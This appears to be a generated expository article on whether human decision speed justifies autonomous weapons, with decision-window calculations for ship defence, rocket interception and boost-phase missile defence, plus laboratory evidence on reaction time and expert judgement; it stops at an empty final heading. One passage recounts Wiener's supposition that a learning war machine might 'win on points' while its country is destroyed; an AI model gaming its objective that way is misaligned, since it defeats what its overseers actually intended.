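# Human speed limits in time-critical engagements and the argument for machine-speed weapons

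## The argument that weapons must act faster than people

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so low that a ship's radar cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon. From then on the crew may have less than a minute before it hits, and the ship's sensors and guns take up part of that time. Many warships therefore carry a close-in weapon system, a short-range automatic gun or missile mount that serves as the last defence. The best known is the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can search for a missile, evaluate it, track it, shoot at it and check for a hit. Once someone has switched it on, it can do all of this without further human action.

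In that mode Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, uses the term for a weapon that, after activation, can select and attack targets with no further action by its operator. One of the oldest arguments for such weapons is that some engagements run faster than a person can think. An engagement is the whole sequence from detecting a target to the weapon's effect. The argument is most persuasive for the ship. People also make it for tanks, drones and armed forces in general, where it is much less obvious that the same reasoning applies.

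### The steps of an engagement

Some steps of an engagement are calculation and some are judgement, and the case for speed is much easier to make for the calculations.

| Step | What has to happen | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice that something is there | Measurement |
| Track | Follow its position and predict its path | Calculation |
| Identify | Work out what it is and whose it is | Measurement, then often judgement |
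| Decide | Rank the threats and settle whether to shoot | Calculation for the ranking, judgement for the rest |
| Fire | Compute an aim point and release the weapon | Calculation |
| Assess | See whether the shot worked and whether to repeat it | Measurement, then the decision again |

Most of the difficulty lies in identifying the target. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment queries an aircraft by radio and marks it friendly if it answers correctly. But a missing answer doesn't prove that the aircraft is hostile, since an airliner, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, may also fail to answer. The sea-skimming missile's speed, height and heading are nearly enough to identify it, because hardly anything else flies towards a warship at twice the speed of sound just above the waves. But when an aircraft flies at an airliner's height and speed, someone has to infer what it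 is doing from its route, its radio silence and the political situation that day.

The decision to fire then requires judgments that radar cannot provide. One is whether the object is hostile. Another is whether shooting is lawful, since the laws of war protect civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to them is excessive for the military gain. A third is whether the shot is worth taking if it might use up the last interceptor or start a war. Ranking threats can also require judgment. A program can sort incoming missiles by seconds to impact or by the value of what each would hit, but a person must first assign those values.

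The US Navy's description of Phalanx, which Saxon quotes, covers all of this with the single word "evaluation". The gun can evaluate by itself because people have already decided what counts as a target and turned that decision into criteria a computer can check. This works to the extent that the criteria fit whatever the gun encounters.

### The premises

Stated step by step, the argument looks like this:

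1. The threat leaves the defender T seconds in which to decide.
2. A person needs more than T seconds.
3. A machine needs less than T seconds.
4. Failing to fire at a real attack is worse than firing at something that turns out not to be one.
5. Therefore the defender should delegate the decision to the machine.

The premises about seconds are empirical, and each leaves out a variable. T is the decision window, the time left for a human decision after subtracting the time needed for sensing, weapon flight and any second shot. Better sensors lengthen it, and several missiles arriving together shorten it. How long a person needs depends on the task. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes far less time than working out why an aircraft has turned towards the ship. A machine that responds within T may still make the wrong decision.

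The fourth premise is a value judgement, and as it stands it is too crude to support the conclusion. How bad each error is matters, but so does how likely each error is. Let $p$ be the probability that the approaching object really is an attack, $L_{\text{miss}}$ the loss from failing to fire at a real attack, and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss from firing at something harmless. If a shot reliably stops the attack, firing makes sense when

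$$p \, L_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\, L_{\text{wrong}}.$$

If losing the ship would be ten times as bad as the wrong shot, the crew should fire whenever $p$, the chance of an attack, exceeds one in eleven, or about 9%. In a declared war, far from any air route, $p$ for a fast, low contact is well above that threshold. In peacetime, under a busy airway, $p$ may be tiny and the wrong shot may kill several hundred passengers.

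This inequality only settles when to fire. Who should make the decision is a separate matter, and it turns on the errors that each would make within T seconds. Say that handing the decision to the machine lowers the share of real attacks that go unanswered by $\Delta_m$, and raises the share of harmless contacts that draw fire by $\Delta_w$. Delegation pays if

$$p \, L_{\text{miss}} \, \Delta_m > (1-p)\, L_{\text{wrong}} \, \Delta_w.$$

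The premises about time bear almost entirely on $\Delta_m$, because a fast machine can stop missiles that a slow operator would let through. They don't determine $\Delta_w$, which depends on how well the machine distinguishes missiles from everything else where it operates. If the machine also makes fewer wrong shots than a hurried person, $\Delta_w$ is negative and the case for delegating is overwhelming. If it makes many more, speed alone can't justify delegating. The argument therefore also needs an empirical premise about accuracy, which its advocates often leave unstated.

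The conclusion also does not follow from the fourth premise, because people can make part of the decision before the missile appears, when they still have hours, and leave only the rest to the machine.

### The narrow form and the wide form

The narrow form of the argument covers last-ditch defence against missiles, rockets and shells on their way to a ship or a base. The attacker's weapon determines T, and the defender cannot change it. The target is usually a munition with nobody inside, which keeps $L_{\text{wrong}}$ low as long as the system has identified it correctly. The defended area is small, and failing to fire may kill the whole crew. Saxon cites a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who counted at least thirty countries with defensive systems that engage on their own under human supervision, for cases in which people may be too slow to respond.

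The wide form of the argument holds that, in war generally, whichever side completes its engagements sooner will win, so armed forces must remove slow human decisions wherever they can. A US Army programme for ground vehicles, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, shows the difference. According to Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the aim was to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The Army maintained that a soldier would still choose from a list of objects that the software had picked out. Planners chose the threefold goal themselves rather than deriving it from the speed of an incoming missile. The goal may be sensible, since a tank crew that shoots second may be destroyed before it can fire.

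Nearly every quantity in the argument differs between the narrow and wide forms. In the wide form, T depends on what the enemy is expected to do, and sometimes only on a preference for tempo. The targets include vehicles and people, so a wrong shot does more harm. A missed shot may lead to a death, or may only lose an opportunity that returns an hour later. Speed and height no longer offer a quick way to identify targets, as they did for the ship. These differences don't refute the wide form, but evidence that Phalanx needs to be automatic supports it very little.

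Saxon draws the opposite conclusion from the wide form of the argument. He thinks that rivalry will keep pushing weapons towards speeds at which nobody can apply the law to them, so designers should limit autonomous weapons to speeds at which operators can still reason. This is at least a coherent proposal for weapons that search for targets to attack, although a side that adopts it alone may lose engagements as a result. It doesn't help a ship under missile attack, because the defender can't control how fast the missile arrives.

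### Gun directors, Fitts's list and Wiener's warning

The division of labour behind these arguments goes back to the anti-aircraft guns of the Second World War. A shell takes several seconds to climb to an aircraft, so the gunners have to aim at the place where the aircraft will be. If the shell needs ten seconds and the aircraft flies at 100 metres a second, that place is a kilometre ahead. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the aircraft's position relative to the gun, $\mathbf{v}$ its velocity and $s$ the shell's average speed, the shell's flight time $\tau$ has to satisfy

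$$|\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}\tau| = s\tau.$$

The unknown $\tau$ appears on both sides because the flight time and the aim point depend on each other. Gun directors, which were mechanical or electrical computers, solved the equation continuously while the aircraft moved. The crew still chose which aircraft to shoot at. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener’s Vision* recounts that Wiener, a mathematician, was working on a new anti-aircraft gun when he and several colleagues developed the science of feedback systems, which he named cybernetics.

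In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that tried to say in general terms which jobs should go to people and which to machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reproduce its famous list of eleven statements. People, on this list, are better at:

- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
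- improvising
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgement

Machines are better at:

- responding quickly to control signals and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
- reasoning deductively, which includes computation
- doing many different things at once

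Under the list, the machine tracks and aims during an engagement, while the operator identifies the target and decides whether to fire. But the list assigns quick response to machines and judgement to people, so it doesn't settle who should do a task that needs both within a few seconds.

The Fitts list has also aged, as its authors expected; they wrote that they could not foresee what machines people would later build. De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put its eleven statements to 249 engineering students and, through a crowdsourcing site, to 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines ahead of humans on detection, perception and long-term memory, the reverse of what Fitts had written. De Winter and Hancock do not report a reversal for judgement. Their study surveyed opinions and did not test machines.

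A deeper objection, which de Winter and Dodou discuss and partly resist, comes from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods. They reject the idea that people and computers have fixed strengths that let a designer simply substitute one for the other. In their view, automating one part of a job changes the rest of it, often in ways nobody planned. The 1951 report partly anticipated this objection by urging great caution about assuming that a person can monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it fails. A navy asks for something very similar from the sailor who supervises a close-in gun.

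*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a lecture given in December 1959 and printed in *Science* the following May, argued that people may be so slow that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified". Wiener gave the example of a driver with working brakes who sees a wall too late to stop. His more careful example was a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and nerves that can move them, but can't stand up because he gets no reliable signals about where his limbs are. Control takes information as well as the power to act, and a fast machine can leave an operator too little time for either. The operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it until too late.

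Wiener started from much the same premise as the advocates of machine-speed weapons, that people are too slow, but he gave different advice. He wrote that if a machine's action is too fast and too irrevocable for anyone to interrupt, the people who start the machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He applied this to "push-button war", in which he expected learning machines to take part. Their makers could not train them on real nuclear wars and would have to use war games, and a machine that had learned to win on points might do so even if its own country did not survive.

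### Approval, veto and advance limits

People can control a weapon's use of force at different moments, and the amount of time they need differs a great deal.

Under approval (often called "human in the loop"), the system fires only if an operator authorizes that engagement. Under veto ("human on the loop"), it fires unless an operator stops it in time. If the decision window is too short for the operator to act, a system under approval holds its fire and the missile gets through, while a system under veto fires just as it would with no operator present. A ship's captain who moves from approval to veto is therefore choosing which error to risk, and this choice restates the fourth premise.

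Limits set in advance use up none of the decision window, because people restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements before activation. This is the kind of control that Wiener's advice points to. The limits can be very loose, though. The Israeli Harpy munition flies over a large area for hours, looks for radars that are transmitting and destroys them. Saxon concludes that the last human decision is the one to launch it. The manufacturer told him that a person is always involved in acquiring targets, but he found that its own promotional material described a weapon that operates autonomously. The people who launch Harpy are not seconds away from being hit by a missile, so that kind of urgency cannot be the reason for its loose limits.

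These forms of control can overlap, as when a crew limits target type and sector and also keeps a veto. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy called a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it was intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator had selected. Saxon doubts that the distinction between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons will remain meaningful, because an operator who reacts by reflex to a screen may contribute very little judgment of his own.

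That worry lies behind the idea of meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. According to Schwarz, most versions require the operator to make a conscious, informed decision, with adequate information about the target, the system and the setting. They also require a predictable, reliable and properly tested system, trained operators, and the possibility of intervening in time. Schwarz values the idea as a legal safeguard but doubts that weapons with artificial intelligence can satisfy it, partly because operators tend to accept a computer's output without checking it (automation bias), and partly because of speed. She points out that Phalanx and its missile-firing relative SeaRAM complete their task within a few seconds. A navy can test the system and train its operators before the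 ship leaves port, but this doesn't give them more time to intervene during an engagement.

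## Calculating how much time a defender has

Basic geometry and a few subtractions give a rough estimate of the decision window, T, for a ship facing a sea-skimming missile. The heights, speeds and delays used here are round, illustrative numbers that do not describe any particular radar or missile, but they are good enough to show which quantities affect T most.

### A missile coming over the horizon

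Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. From a height $h$, the line of sight touches the sea at a distance of about $\sqrt{2Rh}$, where $R$ is the Earth's radius. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which lets a radar see a little further, and engineers usually allow for this by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With $h$ in metres, the distance then comes to about $4.12\sqrt{h}$ km. The missile has a horizon too, and the radar can first see it when the two distances together span the gap between them:

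$$d \approx 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_{\text{radar}}}+\sqrt{h_{\text{missile}}}\right)\ \text{km}.$$

For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or 27.6 km. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 280 m/s, covers that distance in 99 seconds. One at 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, takes 32 seconds.

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar and its computer take 8 seconds to turn the first echoes into a track firm enough to shoot at. Suppose also that the ship's interceptor flies at 900 m/s, and that it must hit the missile at least 2 km out, because wreckage from a closer hit could still strike the ship. The interceptor needs 2.2 seconds to fly those 2 km. Writing $v$ for the missile's speed, $u$ for the interceptor's, $r$ for the distance of the last acceptable intercept and $t_{\text{track}}$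 for the tracking time, the window is

$$T = \frac{d-r}{v} - t_{\text{track}} - \frac{r}{u}.$$

This gives about 81 seconds against the slow missile and 20 against the fast one.

An interceptor can miss, so a careful crew also wants time for a second shot. Say it takes 5 seconds to see whether the first one worked. The second interceptor then needs 2.2 seconds of flight, so the first intercept has to happen 7.2 seconds before the missile reaches the 2 km line. The slow missile travels 2 km in that time and the fast one 6.1 km. The first intercept therefore has to take place 4.0 km from the ship for the slow missile and 8.1 km for the fast one, and the first interceptor has to fly further than the second.

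| | Missile at 280 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from horizon to the 2 km line | 91.6 s | 30.2 s |
| Less tracking | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 2.2 s | 2.2 s |
| Window with one shot | about 81 s | about 20 s |
| Time from horizon to the first of two intercepts | 84.3 s | 22.9 s |
| Less tracking | 8.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Less interceptor flight | 4.5 s | 9.0 s |
| Window that keeps a second shot | about 72 s | about 6 s |

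Keeping a second shot available reduces the time the crew has to approve the first by 9 seconds against the slow missile and by 14 seconds, from 20 to 6, against the fast one. The crew has those 6 seconds only if it has agreed in advance to fire again after a miss. If it wanted 3 seconds to approve the second shot separately, the first intercept would have to move out to 10.7 km, leaving no time to approve the first shot.

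These figures are also optimistic because they assume the radar distinguishes the missile from wave clutter as soon as it crosses the horizon. If the radar first detects the fast missile at 20 km, the crew has 11 seconds for a single shot and no time for a second.

Automating the decision saves only the seconds that people would have spent on it. With these inputs, a missile faster than about 1,000 m/s leaves no time for two shots even if a computer decides instantly, because tracking, interceptor flight and assessment take up all the available time. The case for a machine-speed decision is therefore strongest for missiles that are too fast to give a crew time to think but slow enough for a computer to fit in two shots. Against faster missiles, the ship needs earlier detection or better interceptors, whoever decides.

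### Grenades, mortar bombs and rockets

A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 m away at 300 m/s arrives in 0.33 seconds. That is only slightly longer than a person takes to press a button when a light comes on, and the vehicle's sensors and countermeasures also have to work within that time. A shot from 300 m gives the crew one second. Nobody can approve or veto each interception that quickly, so the crew can control a system that shoots down grenades only in advance, by deciding when to switch it on, which directions it covers and whether soldiers may walk alongside the vehicle.

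Mortar bombs and short-range rockets leave more time because they fly in an arc. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile launched at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ stays in the air for

$$t = \frac{2v\sin\theta}{g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A mortar bomb fired at 200 m/s and 60 degrees flies for 35 seconds and lands 3.5 km away. Allow 8 seconds for detection and tracking, 4 for the interceptor's flight and 3 as a margin before impact, and 20 seconds remain for a decision. A rocket that can just reach 10 km flies for 45 seconds at that range and leaves 30. But if its crew fires the same rocket almost flat from 3 km away, it arrives in about 10 seconds, less than the 15 seconds of deductions.

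The arc also helps the defender because a computer can predict where a projectile will land once a radar has followed part of its path, and can ignore projectiles heading for empty ground. The path is nearly enough to identify the object, as it is for a sea-skimming missile. Twenty seconds to decide about an object the operator has already identified can be more useful than a minute spent trying to identify an aircraft.

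### Many attackers at once

These windows all apply to a single incoming weapon. In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive together than the defenders can handle one by one, so the operator cannot attend to some of them immediately.

Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to check a track and decide, and twelve missiles cross the horizon within 30 seconds, one every 2.5 seconds. Tracks come in four times as fast as the operator can clear them. After 30 seconds, the operator has cleared three and nine are still waiting.

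Whether the operator reaches each missile in time depends on how long it leaves for a decision. If the twelve missiles are slow, each leaves 81 seconds, and an operator who takes them in order of arrival reaches ten in time. If they are fast, each leaves 20 seconds, and the operator can deal with four at most, even by skipping tracks that are already too late to stop. If the crew also wants time for a second shot at the fast missiles, each leaves only 6 seconds, and the operator handles none because a decision takes 10.

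Extra operators help with the queue. If each decision takes 10 seconds, four operators sharing the work perfectly can keep up with one missile every 2.5 seconds. In practice they have to agree who takes which track, and if that adds 3 seconds to each decision, the ship needs six operators to keep the same pace. Two operators may also pick the same missile, each assuming a colleague has the next one. Extra operators let a ship make more decisions at once, but they don't make any single decision faster, so adding them doesn't help when a decision takes 10 seconds and only 6 are available.

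A commander can avoid the queue by treating all twelve tracks as one raid and approving fire on them together. This takes one decision instead of twelve, but nobody checks each track, so a friendly aircraft flying home among them is in serious danger. Waiting to sort friend from enemy is dangerous too. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) describes the January 2024 attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. An attack drone arrived while a friendly drone was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

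Even when the decision is automated, targets still queue for the weapon. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser engages one target at a time and has to stay on it for seconds. If each target takes 6 seconds, the laser gets through five in half a minute, however quickly a computer chooses them.

### Intercepting a ballistic missile while its engines burn

Physicists have worked out in some detail how decision time would limit one kind of defence, intercepting a missile soon after launch. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston, but this defence has to hit it during the boost phase, while the engines are still burning. The bright exhaust then makes the missile easy to see, and it has normally not yet released its warhead or any decoys. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society study of whether the United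 States could stop North Korean missiles, puts this phase at three to five minutes.

Its time budget has the same structure as the ship's. The liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds. Satellites can detect it with confidence about 45 seconds after launch and need another 20 seconds to track its trajectory well enough to aim an interceptor, so the earliest useful shot comes at 65 seconds. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds, and the earliest useful shot comes at 45 seconds. The interceptor has to arrive before the missile is fast enough to reach its target. For interceptors in orbit, the study sets that limit at 285 seconds after launch for the Hwasong-15 and 165 seconds for the Hwasong-18. Protecting Alaska as well would make each limit at least 20 seconds earlier.

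The interceptor has at most 220 seconds of flight time against the Hwasong-15 and 120 against the Hwasong-18, if it launches as soon as a firing solution exists. The American Physical Society calls this firing "almost automatically". It defines decision time as any time added after the first estimate of the trajectory, for example to check whether the object is an intercontinental missile, another type of missile or a deliberate deception. Each second of decision time leaves the interceptor one second less to fly.

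An interceptor with less flight time covers less ground, so the defender needs more of them. Satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment most of them are nowhere near North Korea. The study estimates the number needed so that at least one is always in range of each missile:

| Attack | Interceptors in orbit, no decision time | Interceptors in orbit, 30 s to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
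| Ten Hwasong-15s together | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s together | 16,000 | 36,000 |

A rough calculation explains most of the difference between the two missiles. If reach is proportional to flight time, each interceptor covers a disc whose area grows with the square of that time. Cutting the flight time from 220 seconds to 190 raises the number of interceptors needed by about a third, while cutting it from 120 to 90 raises the number by nearly 80%. The actual penalty for the solid-fuelled missile is larger, partly because the modelled interceptor spends its first 40 seconds or so getting up to speed.

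The American Physical Society puts the initial cost of the 400-interceptor system at 8 to 13 billion dollars, or 20 to 33 million per interceptor. At that price, the 20,000 extra interceptors needed to allow 30 seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-18s would cost at least 400 billion dollars. Cheaper commercial rockets and satellites might cut this by a factor of ten or more, though the Society doubts that a military programme would achieve the full saving. Interceptors on ships or drones face a similar trade-off. For the Hwasong-18, the study finds at best one very small area off the Korean coast from which a fast interceptor could protect the American West Coast, and allowing 30 seconds for a decision eliminates that area.

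These numbers have become politically important because of Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered in January 2025, which is meant to include interceptors in orbit. Nobody outside the programme can check its time budget because its details are still largely secret, according to Lamb and Grego's *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (2026). The orbital interceptors are still competing prototypes. The competitors had completed the first of four test stages by August 2026, and the Pentagon will decide on production only after the fourth, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test*.

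Outside estimates differ mainly on how soon an interceptor could launch. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) define "release time" as the time between the missile's launch and the interceptor's, including detection, assessment and the decision to fire. They model release times of 45, 30 and 15 seconds. The 45-second figure matches the American Physical Society's earliest time for an automatic shot at a solid-fuelled missile, and the 15-second figure assumes a breakthrough in sensing and highly automated command. They also infer that the Congressional Budget Office used about 15 seconds when it priced a comparable system, although the Office did not state a figure. They write that such a system would have "functionally no decision time" and might fire at peaceful space launches or research rockets.

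The Budget Office estimated that stopping a wave of ten missiles would take 7,800 interceptors, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. That is less than half of what the American Physical Society calculated for ten Hwasong-18s with automatic firing. The two estimates may differ in other assumptions, such as the interceptor's speed, but if Stein and colleagues are right about the release time, the Budget Office's number is lower partly because it leaves people no time to decide.

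Better sensors would not by themselves guarantee more time for a human decision. If satellites could produce a firing solution in 15 seconds instead of 45, the designers could give the other 30 to a human, or they could fire 30 seconds sooner and save a great deal of money by launching far fewer satellites. Attackers can also shorten the time available. Stein and colleagues cite the physicist Richard Garwin's 1990 suggestion that a missile with a smaller payload could burn out in 100 seconds. An interceptor that can't leave before 45 seconds would then have 55 seconds to reach it, or 25 if a human took 30 seconds to decide. Lamb (2026) estimates in *The "Golden Dome"* that even an existing missile, launched from the nearest Russian base, could reach Seattle after boosting for only 150 seconds, and that checking whether a rocket is an attacking missile would usually take 30 seconds or more.

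General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who report this, support the programme but object that this leaves open who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system may then take on alone. Keeping human approval in peacetime also means buying more orbital interceptors from the start. If the designers buy 1,600, enough to engage one Hwasong-18 with automatic firing, and the operators then take 30 seconds to approve each shot, often no interceptor will be close enough. Human approval is much easier to keep for the parts of the shield that intercept a warhead later in its flight.

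Boost-phase defence has as little time as a ship's last-ditch defence, but a wrong shot could do far more harm. Interceptors would often have to meet a North Korean missile over China, and the American Physical Society warns that those that missed would come down in China or Russia. Deciding too slowly could also be catastrophic, because a warhead that got through could kill a million people. The system therefore needs to distinguish an attack from a satellite launch reliably, but a shorter release time gives it less evidence to do so. Stein and colleagues add that an opponent could exploit this by regularly launching cheap rockets whose exhaust resembles a real missile's, so that an automatic system uses up its interceptors.

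### Lengthening the window

The six seconds that the fast missile left for a two-shot defence depend on a radar 20 m above the water. Raising it to 30 m moves the horizon out to 31.8 km and the window from 6 seconds to 11. Because distance grows only with the square root of height, a ship's mast soon stops being a practical way to gain time, but an aircraft can go much higher. A radar at 3,000 m sees the same missile at

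$$4.12\left(\sqrt{3000}+\sqrt{5}\right) \approx 235\ \text{km},$$

which the missile needs 276 seconds to cover. Taking off the same tracking time, interceptor flights and assessment leaves about 250 seconds for the two-shot case, more than four minutes for a crew that otherwise had six seconds.

How much the crew can do with those minutes depends on how the interceptors are guided. If the aircraft's radar can guide them beyond the ship's horizon, the crew can start shooting early and try again several times. If only the ship's own radar can guide them, the crew still has the extra time to identify the target but has to take all its shots in the last half-minute or so.

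Keeping an aircraft overhead all day requires several aircraft, with their crews and fuel, and the enemy may shoot down the one on patrol or jam its link to the ship. Its radar also has to find a small missile against the moving sea below. The attacker can also get closer before launching. If it launches the missile 100 km from the ship, the defender has about 90 seconds, even when the aircraft sees the launch.

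A less ambitious option is to put a forward sensor on another ship. A ship posted 30 km out along the likely line of attack detects the fast missile about 35 seconds sooner, which raises the two-shot window from 6 seconds to about 41. But it does not cover attacks from other directions, and it may become the target.

The defender can also use machines to speed up the steps that involve no judgement, which leaves the crew more time to decide. Halving the tracking time from 8 seconds to 4 gives the crew 10 seconds instead of 6. Doubling the interceptor's speed gives them 12.

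Earlier warning, such as a report that an enemy aircraft has just fired or that an attack is likely within the hour, lets the crew do part of the work in advance, although it doesn't move the horizon. They can bring systems to readiness, check which friendly aircraft are nearby and agree what they will shoot at. A reliable warning also raises $p$ in the earlier inequality, the probability that the next fast, low contact is an attack. A false warning raises the crew's estimate of $p$ but not $p$ itself, which makes a mistaken shot at a harmless aircraft more likely. Warnings also become outdated, and crews can't remain at their highest readiness for weeks.

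The consequences of acting on a warning also matter. Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model because its sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection, without human involvement, under rules that people wrote and rehearsed beforehand. Rules that are good enough for sirens may not be good enough for interceptors, because an interceptor fired in error may kill someone or start a war, while a false siren sends people into shelters for a while.

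A defender can gain minutes to decide whether to fire at a ballistic missile by intercepting it later, in the midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space. This phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes on a flight from North Korea, according to a study by the American Physical Society. By then the warhead may be travelling among decoys, which make it harder to identify, and the society doubts that the existing American midcourse system can deal with them reliably.

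An exclusion zone gives a ship's crew more time to respond to aircraft and boats. A government announces that anything entering an area without permission risks attack, which keeps most harmless traffic away and gives the crew an early reason to question whatever comes in. If the zone extends 100 km from the ship, an aircraft flying at 250 m/s takes 400 seconds to cross it, long enough for several radio calls and a change of course. The zone adds no time against a sea-skimming missile, which stays below the radar's horizon for most of the way. It also closes sea lanes and air routes, which few governments can do for long in busy waters. Some civilian pilots and captains will miss the announcement or stray inside, and they keep their civilian status if they do.

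## Laboratory evidence on human speed and supervision

In the ship calculation, the crew had about 81 seconds to decide on a slow missile and 20 on a fast one, or 6 if it wanted to keep the option of a second shot. Psychologists have timed quick responses and harder judgements, and have studied what happens when a person supervises a machine that does most of a task.

### Pressing the right button

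Simple reaction time is how long someone takes to make one known response to one expected signal. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured it in 1,469 New Zealanders aged 18 to 65. A bull's eye flashed on a screen every 1 to 1.8 seconds, and people clicked a mouse as soon as they saw it. Over 120 trials they took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correcting for screen and mouse delays. The oldest group was only 21 milliseconds slower than the youngest.

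Choosing among several responses takes longer. In 1885 a German researcher named Merkel had people rest their fingers on ten keys and lift the finger that matched a numeral. *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts how William Hick, and later Ray Hyman, found that response time in such tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of choices. The usual modern form of the Hick–Hyman law is

$$RT = T_0 + a\log_2 N,$$

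where $N$ is the number of equally likely alternatives, $T_0$ is the response time when there is only one, and $a$ is the time that each doubling adds. Hick himself used $N+1$, because he counted the absence of any signal as one more possibility.

If $T_0$ is 0.23 seconds and $a$ is 0.15 seconds, a fairly typical laboratory value, an operator needs 0.38 seconds to choose between two buttons, 0.68 seconds with eight, and only 1.13 seconds with 64. Practice shortens these times, and *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had.

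When the alternatives are not equally likely, Hyman's version replaces $\log_2 N$ with the average information in the signal,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose 99 contacts in 100 call for "ignore" and one calls for "alarm". $H$ is then only 0.08 bits, and the average response takes about 0.24 seconds, hardly longer than a simple reaction. But almost all the responses in that average are to the expected signal. People respond more slowly to the rare signal, which is the one that matters to an air-defence crew.

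Choosing a button takes about a second at most, so it can't be what makes a six-second window too short. People in these experiments know at once what they have seen and which response it calls for, while an operator looking at an unidentified track has to work both out.

### Why accuracy takes time

People make more mistakes when they answer faster. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, reviews the evidence and notes that the same is true of insects and rodents as well as primates. The usual explanation is that the information needed for a decision is noisy and arrives gradually, so answering more accurately means waiting for more of it.

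Psychologists often model this as a running total. Each new piece of evidence moves the total towards "hostile" or "harmless", and the person answers when it reaches a threshold on either side. A higher threshold means fewer errors and a longer wait. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the thresholds are symmetric, the average decision time $D$ for an error rate $e$ is

$$D = c\,(1-2e)\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e},$$

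where $c$ depends on how informative the evidence is.

Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% makes the decision take about 2.6 times as long. Suppose an operator reaches 10% errors in 4 seconds, which fits inside the six-second window. Reaching 1% takes about 10 seconds, which fits only if the crew gives up its second shot. If the evidence is also half as strong relative to the noise, $c$ quadruples and the same operator needs about 41 seconds to reach 1%, which is too long for the fast missile but possible for the slow one.

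The model assumes that useful evidence keeps arriving, but often it doesn't. An aircraft that flies straight and doesn't respond to radio calls may look much the same after 20 seconds as after 5. The operator learns more only when it turns, descends or answers. A computer can process each radar return in milliseconds, but it also has to wait for the next one. A faster processor therefore helps most when the evidence has already arrived and a person is too slow to combine it.

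### How experienced officers decide

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air 655, and the US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers put naval teams in simulated combat centres, presented them with ambiguous aircraft, and tested new displays and training.

The programme drew on a theory that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues had developed by interviewing fire commanders in the 1980s. The commanders said that in roughly four decisions out of five they had recognised the kind of fire they were facing and done what usually works, rather than comparing options as the researchers had expected. When they had time, they imagined how the action would play out and changed it if they saw a problem. Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) found much the same among officers on Aegis cruisers, who compared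 options in only about one decision in twenty. The officers spent most of their effort working out what was happening.

A screen that ranks possible actions helps with a step officers mostly skip. The Navy's researchers instead built displays that set out the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, so an officer who had settled on "attacking fighter" could see what didn't fit. They also worked on team communication. Entin and Serfaty (1999) trained naval teams to notice rising stress and to send the commander information before he asked for it. These teams did better in later simulations than teams without the training.

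Recognition is fast enough for some engagements that would leave no time to compare options. But much of the evidence for it comes from people explaining their own decisions afterwards, and they may remember recognising a situation confidently when they were partly confused. Recognition also depends on having learned the right patterns. Kahneman and Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn from it. Fire commanders see many fires, but naval officers see few real attacks and many simulated ones, whose patterns depend on the designers' choices. An officer might therefore recognise a sea-skimming missile reliably and still misread a civilian aircraft that behaves like the attackers in an exercise.

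### Watching a machine and taking over from it

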